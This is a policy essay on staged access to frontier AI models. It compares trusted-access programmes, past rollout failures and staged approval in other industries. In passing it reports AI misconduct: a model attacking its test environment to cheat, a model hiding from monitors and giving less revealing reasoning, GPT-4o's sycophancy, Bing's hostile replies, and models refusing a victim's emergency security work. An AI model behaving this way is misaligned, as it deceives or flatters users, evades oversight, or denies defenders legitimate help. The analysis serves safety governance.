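Trusted access combines vetting, weaker filters and monitoring. Applicants to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program explain their work, and Anthropic decides whether to approve them. The programme has three tiers, Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on the same models for each tier. For example, a hospital's security team might only need to confirm that a flaw is real, while a company hired to break into its clients' networks needs help with attacks. Users who reach Claude through another company's software can't get Specialized Access.

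Monitoring is the main check on users after Anthropic approves them. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days, but some approved cybersecurity customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. This exception lasts until Anthropic introduces a system that checks data stored on the customer's own servers. These customers may be very trustworthy, but Anthropic originally justified keeping the data as a way to detect attacks spread across many requests, and such attacks will be harder to detect without it. A small contractual change like this could undermine an earlier safeguards decision.

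In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the two products differ only in their safeguards. Both use the same model, so most capability tests apply to both, but Anthropic needs different evidence that each is safe.

| | Fable | Mythos through trusted access | Mythos inside Claude Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | General public | Vetted organisations and some individuals | Claude Enterprise customers |
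| What they can do | Use the model, except for risky requests | Use the model with weaker filters | Receive lists of flaws and suggested fixes |
| Main reason to expect little misuse | The filters are hard to get round | Anthropic has vetted the users and monitors them | Users can't instruct the model directly |
| What could undermine that reason | A universal jailbreak | A stolen account or careless vetting | Customers scanning code that isn't theirs |

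For a safeguards decision, the June releases of Fable and Mythos were two separate deployments, although Anthropic launched them together. Failed attacks on Fable's filters don't show that a newly approved Mythos customer is honest, and a clean record among vetted Glasswing partners shows little about how well the filters work. A single document could cover both releases if it assessed them separately.

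### GPT-5.6 Sol spends two weeks in preview

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 Sol while Fable was offline. In June the White House set up optional evaluations of the most powerful American models before their commercial release, according to Expansión's *Anthropic lanza Fable 5, su IA más potente con restricciones por ciberseguridad* (2026). The government then asked OpenAI to limit its new model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI began a preview in late June with customers approved by the Trump administration and released the model to the public on 9 July.

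The government influenced who got early access and how the rollout began without issuing an export-control order like the one Anthropic had received. OpenAI may have felt it had little choice, since the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. It is unclear what the preview or the government's review showed that made a public release acceptable two weeks later. OpenAI later wrote that it had significantly strengthened its protections for GPT-5.6, including by adding new classifiers for hacking requests, but it did not say whether it did so before the preview or because of it.

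### GPT-6 Astra and its many groups of users

OpenAI gave more reasons for its next release. On 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In tests by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also said that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", using the wording of its Preparedness Framework.

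OpenAI's evidence covered misuse by customers and harmful actions by the model itself. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, which might catch an attempt that the model would answer.

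OpenAI gave Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation to see whether it would cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools for an outside customer, and can stop suspicious actions. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, that Astra could sometimes hide from its monitors when researchers told it to, and that its written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal wrongdoing.

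On 1 September OpenAI was still running a new wave of red-teaming, in which its latest automated attackers looked for jailbreaks. It had run new rounds by the launch on 3 September. So it had announced that the safeguards were sufficient before some of the testing was finished. This is acceptable if the last tests were an extra check that could have stopped the launch, but OpenAI didn't publish a result that would have stopped it.

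OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of "alpha testers". A spokesperson told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to watch how Astra performed for them, then expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse, though it gave no number for either aim.

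The rollout to ordinary customers was faster and less orderly. Enterprise customers on OpenAI's cybersecurity platform got Astra first, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Other subscribers complained, and OpenAI reset their usage limits as compensation. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that Business and Pro customers began to get the model a day after the launch. On 13 September, *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* (Parvez, 2026) still addressed readers who might be waiting for access. Nothing in this order suggests that OpenAI trusted Pro subscribers more than Plus subscribers.

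### Did one determination cover Astra's whole rollout?

OpenAI announced a single finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It had planned to release the model broadly from the start, so the finding probably covered all the paid ChatGPT plans and the API. If OpenAI judged the safeguards against the largest of these audiences, it did not need to decide again for each plan a day or a week later. Such a judgment would be the stricter form of the one-time rule.

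The September finding applies less clearly to the advanced cybersecurity functions. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would limit them to a few testers, so this limit was part of the reason the release was acceptable. Opening Daybreak Blue to more organisations loosens that limit. Under the scope clause in OpenAI's framework, the company would have a weak argument for relying on the finding alone, unless its Safeguards Report had already assessed the larger group. OpenAI set a condition for widening access, but it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group has to confirm that it has been met.

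In October, OpenAI extended the GPT-6 family to everyone on ChatGPT, which more than 1.2 billion people use each week. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can now give you interactive answers* reported that free users and those on the cheap Go plan got a lighter model, GPT-6 Luna, while other paying users got GPT-6 Sol in the main chat window. Free users therefore did not get Astra in this step. Clubic's *GPT‑6 pour tous* notes that Luna costs software developers a twentieth as much as Sol and scores about a dozen points lower in OpenAI's own test of web research.

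| Group | Access | Likely basis for the safeguards decision |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha testers | Astra with advanced cybersecurity functions | Trust in the selected users, plus monitoring |
| Enterprise, Business, Pro and Plus customers, and the API | Astra with standard safeguards | The finding of 1 September |
| Daybreak Blue organisations, after the alpha testers | Astra with advanced cybersecurity functions | OpenAI's confidence after watching the alpha testers |
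| Free and Go users, in October | GPT-6 Luna | Evidence about a different model |

The middle column shows why the number of customers alone can't classify the steps. Moving from Pro to Plus added users under the same safeguards, while Daybreak Blue could add far fewer people but let them do much more. The free rollout added the most people and also replaced the model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 drew on Astra's safety improvements and resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it referred readers to a system card. Separate results for Luna would help in judging the free tier. Free users got access only a day after subscribers, so OpenAI must have gathered almost all of its evidence, whatever it was, before subscribers got access.

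### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to a limited group instead of the public. It is unclear whether Google had opened Argon to everyone by early December. In November, Anthropic compared its new models with another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon. That is consistent with Argon still being restricted, but Anthropic could have had other reasons for its choice.

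### Who should choose the first users?

Critics have objected to how developers restrict access and how they choose who gets it. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, some accused it of "fear marketing", or exaggerating the danger to make the product sound impressive. Expansión reported that several companies that used Mythos later confirmed its abilities. Their confirmation weakens the accusation, though a company with a real safety concern can still benefit from the publicity.

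A more serious problem is that many organisations were left out. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, asked about the companies and countries without access and called for a regulator like the one that approves medicines in the United States. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, at most 0.1% of that number. Anthropic has responded by continuing to expand the programme, building Mythos into products that other companies already use, and offering $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These measures help, but Anthropic still decides who gets access first.

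Strict safeguards can also leave defenders without help in an emergency. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused. It had to use an open-source Chinese model instead, Forlini reports. OpenAI has acknowledged that limiting Astra will prevent some legitimate security work. But Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, said in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that without suitable safeguards the same abilities could make attackers more effective.

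Mowshowitz offers another defence of strict filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the public was never going to get unrestricted Mythos, so people should compare Fable with Opus, the weaker model they would otherwise have used all the time. That is a good argument for someone who wants help with an essay or a spreadsheet, but it doesn't help a small hospital that needs the functions Fable blocks, which is why the speed and fairness of vetting matter.

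OpenAI declined to name its alpha testers, so outsiders can't tell whether it left out important defenders. Anthropic was more open about its launch partners. Most are large companies, and several sell access to its models. Early users with commercial ties to a developer can still produce very unwelcome findings. Researchers at Amazon, a launch partner, found the jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension.

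Letting the government choose who gets access also has problems. It approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol and the first organisations to regain Mythos 5, and at one point it objected to expanding Glasswing. Officials can consider national security in ways a company can't, and they don't profit from the launch. But in June they acted on a jailbreak whose seriousness was disputed, and Anthropic learned little from the order about what would satisfy them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a process could also cover later steps, for example by requiring officials to explain which safeguards would have to improve before another 70 companies could join.

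## Does a limited first stage reveal the problems of the later ones?

OpenAI plans to watch how a few alpha testers use Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions before it admits more organisations. A small first stage limits the damage while it lasts, because few people have the functions. But only if the problems of later stages can already appear in the first, and somebody notices them, does it give OpenAI a reason to admit more people. Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, a ChatGPT update in 2025 and Grok's image editor in early 2026 all had serious faults, and there is a good public record of how those faults became known.

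### Bing's long conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, using OpenAI's model GPT-4. People joined from a waiting list and signed in with a Microsoft account. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the company limited the number of users to learn how people used and misused the chatbot, so that it could deal with problems before a broader release. Microsoft and OpenAI had already begun red-teaming GPT-4 without extra safeguards in late summer 2022, and experts had then attacked the Bing chatbot itself in several rounds.

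The preview still exposed a new problem within days. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. After the first week of testing, in over 169 countries, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke it into an unintended tone. Microsoft thought that the model lost track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone.

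Microsoft then capped conversations at 5 turns, each a question and a reply, and allowed each user 50 turns a day. The limits made little difference to most people. According to Microsoft's next *The new Bing & Edge* post, the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

That 1% also helps explain why the preview revealed the problem. If one conversation in 100 is that long, the chance that 500 conversations include none is under 1%, so even a small preview would contain a few. Not every long conversation goes wrong, but a user will notice if a chatbot says it loves them, and a journalist will probably write about it. The testers also used the same chatbot that Microsoft planned to give everyone else, and some tested it harder than most later users would, in sessions of up to two hours.

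User ratings alone would have given Microsoft little warning, since 71% of the ratings for the AI-powered answers in the same week were positive.

Microsoft raised the cap in small steps, soon to 6 turns per conversation and then to 10 on 8 March, when an executive cited "steady progress with quality of experience", as Digital Trends reported. By 1 June the limit was 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. That was twice the length at which Microsoft had first described the fault, so the cap could no longer be the main safeguard. Small increases were a sensible way to check whether the repairs worked, since Microsoft could lower the limit again at any time. But the executive gave no measurement that outsiders could compare with the results from February.

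Microsoft had received a warning at an even earlier stage, in India, where it began testing a chat feature called Sydney, based on older models, in late 2020. In November 2022 a user there wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not verify the replies, but they resembled what Roose saw three months later. Microsoft's chief technology officer told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Even if that is true, users outside the lab had apparently discovered them before the preview began. The Star (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix responses of this kind. If so, the earlier stage did reveal the fault, and Microsoft began the preview before fixing it.

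### A test that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The case shows how a small test can go well and still miss a common fault, but it isn't evidence about what happens when new users arrive, because OpenAI was replacing a model rather than widening access to one.

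OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch:

- Offline tests, in which the model answers prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy.
- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
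- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results, people seemed to like it.

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which wasn't the problem here. OpenAI had to choose whether to trust the good results or its experts' vague doubts. It launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI was measuring thumbs up and down, which version people preferred, and how they used it, and a model that flatters people can do well on all of these. Suppose 60% of users prefer the new version. With 1,000 users, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. The larger test gives a more precise estimate of how much people like the model, but neither test measures whether it agrees with them when it shouldn't. OpenAI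 had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs up and down, and believes this made the model more agreeable. The A/B test therefore rewarded some of the same behaviour that the training had wrongly encouraged.

Because the rollout was fast, the mistake affected more people. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, the day after it began, and watched for two days how people used the new version. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of them until Sunday, at most about 25 million people would have had it, and their reactions would probably have revealed the same fault.

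OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. For some updates, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers give direct feedback. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which is more useful than a thumbs down. But they may differ from the people a sycophantic model is most likely to hurt, such as those who rely on ChatGPT for advice about a crisis at home. OpenAI noted that it had seen much less of this deeply personal use a year earlier. An early stage can therefore become unrepresentative as use changes, even if its users were typical at the time.

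### Grok's image editor

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is also available on his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X offered its users a Grok feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. People used it to make images of strangers undressed or in sexual poses, and some of those pictured were children. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January.

The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or about 3 million images, but it also counted men and children. The group analysed a sample of 20,000 images with help from AI and applied the result to all 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Independent reported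 that almost 25,000 of the images contained children.

If those shares had been similar in a small trial, X would almost certainly have noticed the problem. At 65%, ten random images would almost certainly have included a sexualised one. A random sample of 1,000 would have included about five that contained children. The early shares might have been lower, because Grok posted its images publicly on X and users could copy each other's requests. But the problem was already obvious by New Year. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports a study by the research group AI Forensics, which found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images it examined from 25 December to 1 January.

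X still took eight more days to restrict the feature, so a lack of evidence was not the main failure. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A limited first stage would have reduced the number of victims, but it would have prevented the wider harm only if somebody had had the time to look at the images and the authority to stop the launch.

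Grok also differs from the other two cases because most of the harm fell on people who weren't using the feature. In a private trial, users would have had little to complain about, and the people in the photos might never have found out. Posting the images publicly made the harm much worse, but it also let victims, journalists and researchers see what was happening.

### Did charging for the feature work?

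X moved Grok's image generation on its platform from free to paid access after widespread condemnation (Nolan, 2026). Only people whose names and card details X held could then use Grok to make images there, and TechSpot presumed the idea was that identifiable people would behave better. But anyone could still make images for free in the separate Grok app, which doesn't post them publicly.

A payment requirement can reduce the number of users and deter people who fear being traced, but it doesn't stop subscribers without that fear. It also helps a victim little to know that the person who digitally undressed her had paid. Users could easily avoid paying by using the free app. Payment was therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of abuse on its own, although it could have supported a model that refused the requests.

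X soon added technical limits, and by 15 January it had told Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, that it had measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but continued the formal investigation it had opened on 12 January, three days after X began charging. Those limits may not have been enough either. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited an undated Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images on request, even when users said the people in them had not consented.

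Regulators are also asking what X did before it launched the feature. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that the UK's Online Safety Act requires a platform to update its assessment of the risks from illegal content before it makes a significant change to its service. This material-change rule is legally binding, and a company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act in January. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X sent it a special risk assessment before deploying Grok functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks.

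Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Without a recorded reason for considering Grok safe, X had nothing to check the new feature against. Neither regulator has published a finding on whether charging users was an adequate safeguard. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) listed the British case as open in mid-October, and Vergnolle described the European case as undecided in early December.

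British law, like X's restriction, leaves a gap for the standalone Grok app. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the app, because the Act generally covers images from a chatbot only if users can share them with each other, the chatbot searches the internet, or the images are pornographic. For pornographic images, the law requires age checks. A function that needs a risk assessment on a social network may therefore need none in a separate app that runs the same model.

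### Which faults an early stage can show

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that it tests extensively for known severe risks before a launch but relies partly on real use to find subtle problems, such as a change in tone. Whether a limited stage can reveal a fault depends mostly on how often the fault occurs, who encounters it, and whether anyone would report it.

| Kind of fault | Example | Can a limited stage show it? | What the developer needs |
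|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible | Bing's long conversations, Grok's images | Yes, often within days | The same functions as in later stages, and staff who can act on reports |
| Frequent but pleasing to users | GPT-4o's sycophancy | Only with the right measure | A test for that behaviour, and attention to experts' doubts |
| Tied to a kind of user | Bad advice to people in a crisis, a filter that fails in Tagalog | Only if those users take part | Targeted recruitment and separate results for each group |
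| Rare and severe | Help with a biological weapon | Almost never | Evidence that doesn't depend on waiting for a case |

When a fault affects only one group of users, choosing the right people for a limited stage matters more than admitting many. Let g be the share of users who belong to the group, and f the share of that group who run into the fault. By the rule of three, a stage needs about 3/(gf) randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. If 1% of users belong to the group and 5% of those run into the fault, the stage needs 6,000 users. If the developer recruits only from the group, 60 are enough. If its vetting excludes the group, the stage won't reveal the fault however many users it admits.

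Some groups are hard to recruit. A developer shouldn't recruit people in a mental health crisis to try an untested chatbot. It could instead ask clinicians to write realistic conversations and judge the model's replies, then watch closely for problems when it admits the public. Tagalog speakers are easy to recruit, so a developer that launches in the Philippines without having tried its filter on them has skipped an easy test.

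### Evidence for rare and severe faults

Running a limited preview for longer does little to reveal the rarest faults. If a fault occurs once a year per million accounts, a preview with 10,000 accounts would take 100 years, on average, to produce one case. For such faults, the developer has to base the decision to widen access on evidence it creates deliberately, such as tests of the model with its refusals removed, attacks by skilled testers on the safeguards that the next group will face, and forecasts based on near misses.

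Simulated conversations can cover far more cases than human testers can. For Bing, Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, and an AI system played the user. GPT-4 then labelled the results, following guidelines that Microsoft had refined until its labels largely matched human ones. Microsoft repeated the measurements each time the product or its safeguards changed. A developer could do the same before each widening of access, with templates for the new languages, functions or users. However, people can only write templates for kinds of harm they have already thought of.

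Developers can test monitoring without waiting for real attackers. During a preview, staff could mix 300 dangerous test requests into ordinary traffic without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers catch every one, the rule of three puts the share they miss below about 1%. Developers should then repeat the test with as many flagged requests as the next stage will produce, because a team that catches everything at 2,000 flags a day may miss a lot at 20,000.

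All these tests can miss an attack that nobody on the developer's side has thought of, as may have happened with the disputed jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension. Fable had no restricted stage, so the case concerns the limits of testing before a launch. A developer can reduce the problem by hiring attackers who did not help build the safeguards and keeping them on after the launch, when they can also try attacks the public has discovered.

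## What would a separate safeguards decision at each step involve, and would it be worth the cost?

Drug companies, robotaxi operators and software firms also widen access to new products in stages, with different rules for moving from one stage to the next. A drug company needs new evidence from each phase of testing, while a robotaxi company needs permission for specific changes. A software company can let an update roll out automatically and stop it if the harm reaches a preset limit. An AI developer could borrow from all three, but these rules weren't designed for a product that some customers will try to use as a weapon.

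### Drug trials

In the United States, a new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before approval. FDA's *Step 3*, a guide from the national drug regulator, gives typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

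Multiplying these shares gives only 6 or 7 drugs getting through Phase 3 for every 100 that enter Phase 1.

Researchers use each phase of drug testing to answer questions the previous one left open. In Phase 1, they learn how much of the drug people can tolerate and its immediate side effects. Phase 2 trials are too small to show whether the drug works, but researchers use the results to design Phase 3, which tests the benefit and provides most of the safety data. The regulator keeps monitoring safety after approval, when researchers study several thousand more patients in Phase 4 trials.

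Before the first trial, the regulator has 30 days to review the company's plans. It can delay or stop the research with a "clinical hold" if participants would face unreasonable risk or the application contains too little information about the risks. Such holds are rare. During the trials, the company must report serious side effects and any new study plans.

Researchers can also write a stopping rule before the first patient enrols, such as ending the trial if 5 of the first 100 patients develop liver damage. That way, nobody has to decide during the trial how much harm is too much, while hoping for a good result.

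AI developers could copy the stopping rules used in drug trials and the practice of asking a new question at each stage. But patients don't try to make a drug more dangerous. Phase 3 participants also have the condition the drug is meant to treat, so they resemble later patients far more than vetted testers resemble the public. Rare harms matter more for AI, because a side effect that a trial misses usually harms one patient at a time, while one person who gets help with a biological weapon could kill thousands. Phase 3 alone also takes at least a year, longer than the roughly five months Anthropic took to replace Fable 5 with Fable 5.2.

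### Driverless cars in California

In California, a robotaxi company needs permits from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. In 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through several expansions and restrictions of its service.

By that summer, Cruise could offer free driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, but could charge only in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August, the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge at any time of day. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *CPUC Approves Permits for Cruise and Waymo to Charge Fares* (2023), one commissioner acknowledged that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers. The city had wanted the commission to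 expand the service gradually and set safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

At the time, Cruise had 300 cars on the road at night and 100 during the day. Both companies promised to add cars gradually but gave no numbers (Axios, *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco*, 2023). About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring the Cruise car's passenger. While it investigated, the DMV told Cruise to halve its fleet to 50 cars by day and 150 at night (Hull, 2023). On 2 October, an unknown driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023).

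The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October, 75 days after the commission's approval. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several grounds, including that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver, so the DMV had returned it to an earlier stage without ending the programme.

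This history is weak evidence that a slower expansion would have prevented the October collision. Cruise could already run free rides anywhere in the city before August, so the car might have been on that street anyway. The history is stronger evidence that a regulator needs a quick way to reverse a step, including one that another agency has just approved.

California adopted new rules in 2026. Companies must generally complete 50,000 test miles at each level of authorisation, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven changes that need fresh approval:

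- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a maximum speed more than 15 miles per hour above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

For most vehicles, the company must complete another 25,000 test miles and submit an updated safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the cars are safe. It can't make the change until the DMV approves it. This is a material-change rule in which the regulator has decided beforehand which changes are material.

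Fleet size isn't on the DMV's list, so a company could go from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same area without asking the DMV again, although the DMV can cut the fleet if problems appear. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, has argued that duties to plan for emergencies should grow with the fleet and the area it serves, partly in response to robotaxis that stopped in the streets during power outages in December 2025. The DMV's list has the same gap as most AI frameworks, which contain little about growth in numbers.

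The comparison has other limits. Test miles are useful evidence because road hazards aren't usually designed to exploit a car's weaknesses, whereas jailbreaks are written to exploit a model's. A car that drives into a construction zone is also easy to spot, while someone who misuses a model will try to hide it. Taking a car off the road stops it from doing more damage, but a user who has learned how to make a weapon keeps that knowledge after losing access.

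### Automatic expansion of software updates

Software companies often release updates to a small share of users first. Apple's App Store, for instance, can spread an update over seven days on a fixed schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes a way to set the size of each stage automatically.

Before the release, the company sets a budget for harm, such as 1,000 extra cancelled subscriptions, and the probability it will accept of exceeding that budget. At each stage, it gives the update to a random group of users, compares them with users who still have the old version, and estimates how much of the budget it has used. An algorithm then sets the next group to the largest size that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within the limit for that stage. If even a small group would be too risky, nobody else gets the update. The target is half of all users, which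 gives the most precise comparison between the two versions.

Suppose a company accepts a probability δ of exceeding the budget over the whole release, which has T equal stages. If Δ is the limit on that probability at each stage, then (1 − Δ)^T must be at least 1 − δ. With ten stages and δ at 5%, Δ can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%.

Suppose the first 10,000 users cancel 20 more subscriptions than a comparison group of the same size. The company then has 980 cancellations left in its budget. If the estimated rate of two extra cancellations per 1,000 users were exact, it could give the update to another 490,000 people. Because an estimate based on 20 cases is imprecise, the algorithm would choose a smaller group.

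Li and colleagues simulated 5,000 releases for each of five kinds of data. In four of the five, the release exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, well below the 5% they had allowed. They also compared the algorithm with a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated data for individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen a schedule roughly like the one the algorithm produced when it saved part of the budget for later stages.

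The method failed in the fifth kind of simulation, where the update became more harmful at every stage. The algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones, so it kept underestimating the harm. A developer would have the same problem if it used results from vetted testers to decide how many members of the public to admit. Li and colleagues also assume that one user's results don't affect another's, which stops being true once someone posts a jailbreak online.

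For the most severe harms, the main problem is the budget, because the algorithm learns from harm that has already happened and no developer can treat any number of biological attacks as acceptable. The method suits frequent, measurable problems much better, such as harmless requests that the model refuses or flagged requests that nobody has read. It is also fast enough for products that change every few months, although a developer that replaces the model halfway through a release can't assume that the earlier results still apply.

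### A worked example with four steps

The invented model from earlier sections went to 500 vetted testers, then 2 million subscribers, then 50 million free users. Suppose the developer next launches it in the Philippines and gains another 5 million free users, many of whom write in Tagalog. All the numbers are illustrative. A separate decision at each step could look like this.

| | Testers | Subscribers | Free users | Philippines |
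|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The testers are trustworthy | The model resists attacks, and reviewers catch misuse | Reviewers can keep up, and banned users can't easily return | The safeguards work as well in Tagalog |
| Evidence | Identity checks, and rejection of all 100 fake applications | No success in 1,000 expert attacks, and reviewers catch all 300 planted requests | A one-week trial at full volume, and at most 10 successes in 200 attempts to evade a ban | No success in 1,000 attacks by native speakers, and reviewers catch all 300 planted requests |
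| Daily review capacity per million users | 3,000 flags | 1,500 flags | 600 flags | 600 flags |
| Who decides | Head of safety | Chief executive, with a veto for the head of safety | The same, with a veto for a board committee | Head of safety |
| Condition for stopping | A tester shares an account | A jailbreak gives serious help with a weapon | Any flag waits more than 24 hours | Reviewers miss more than 1% of planted requests |
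| Withdrawal | Close all 500 accounts | Send risky requests to an older model, then suspend access if necessary | Stop new sign-ups, then close the free tier | Send Tagalog requests to an older model, then block the region |

The stopping conditions accumulate, so a jailbreak that would stop the subscriber stage would also stop the two later ones.

The review capacity needed depends on the number of requests. A tester sends 20 a day, a subscriber 10 and a free user 4, and the filter flags one request in 10,000. A million subscribers therefore produce 1,000 flags a day. The developer adds 50% for busy days, so it needs capacity to review 1,500 flags a day.

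If one reviewer can read 250 flags a day, the existing team of 20 can handle 5,000. Serving the subscribers requires capacity for 3,000, so the team is large enough. Adding the free users raises the requirement to 33,000 flags and 132 reviewers. The developer would have to hire 112 people or make the filter more accurate before it could open the free tier. Extending access to the Philippines would require another 12 reviewers, all able to read Tagalog.

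The evidence needed at each step depends on the main claim. Rejecting 100 fake applications shows that the vetting works fairly well, but that is irrelevant once anyone can subscribe. The developer therefore needs results from expert attacks before the second step, even if no tester has misused the model. For the Philippines, it can reuse the tests of dangerous capabilities and focus on language.

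Stopping a rollout should be easier than starting it. A shift manager who sees that flags have waited more than 24 hours could halt new sign-ups immediately, but only the people who approved the step could resume them. Similarly, when California urgently restricts a robotaxi company, the company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

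The developer could also automate part of the third step. It might admit 5 million free users a week for ten weeks, with software that pauses admissions whenever the queue of unread flags grows too long. Executives wouldn't have to approve each batch, because they would already have approved all 50 million users and set the condition for pausing. They would still have to make a new decision if someone found a jailbreak, since a count of unread flags might not reveal it.

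Much of this work can be done without delaying the launch. While the preview is still running, testers can attack the model to see whether its safeguards hold without vetting. Reviewers can practise on a larger queue while only subscribers have access. A failed test would delay the launch, as it is meant to.

Suppose the decision about free users still takes two extra weeks and costs $20 million in staff time and lost revenue. If a serious incident would cause $10 billion in damage, the decision pays for itself if it lowers the chance of one by 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change reliably, but it seems achievable when a team of 20 would otherwise receive enough flags to occupy 132 people. For a launch in New Zealand after one in Australia, the reduction might be close to zero, and even a cheap review could be a waste.

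### The case for deciding at every step

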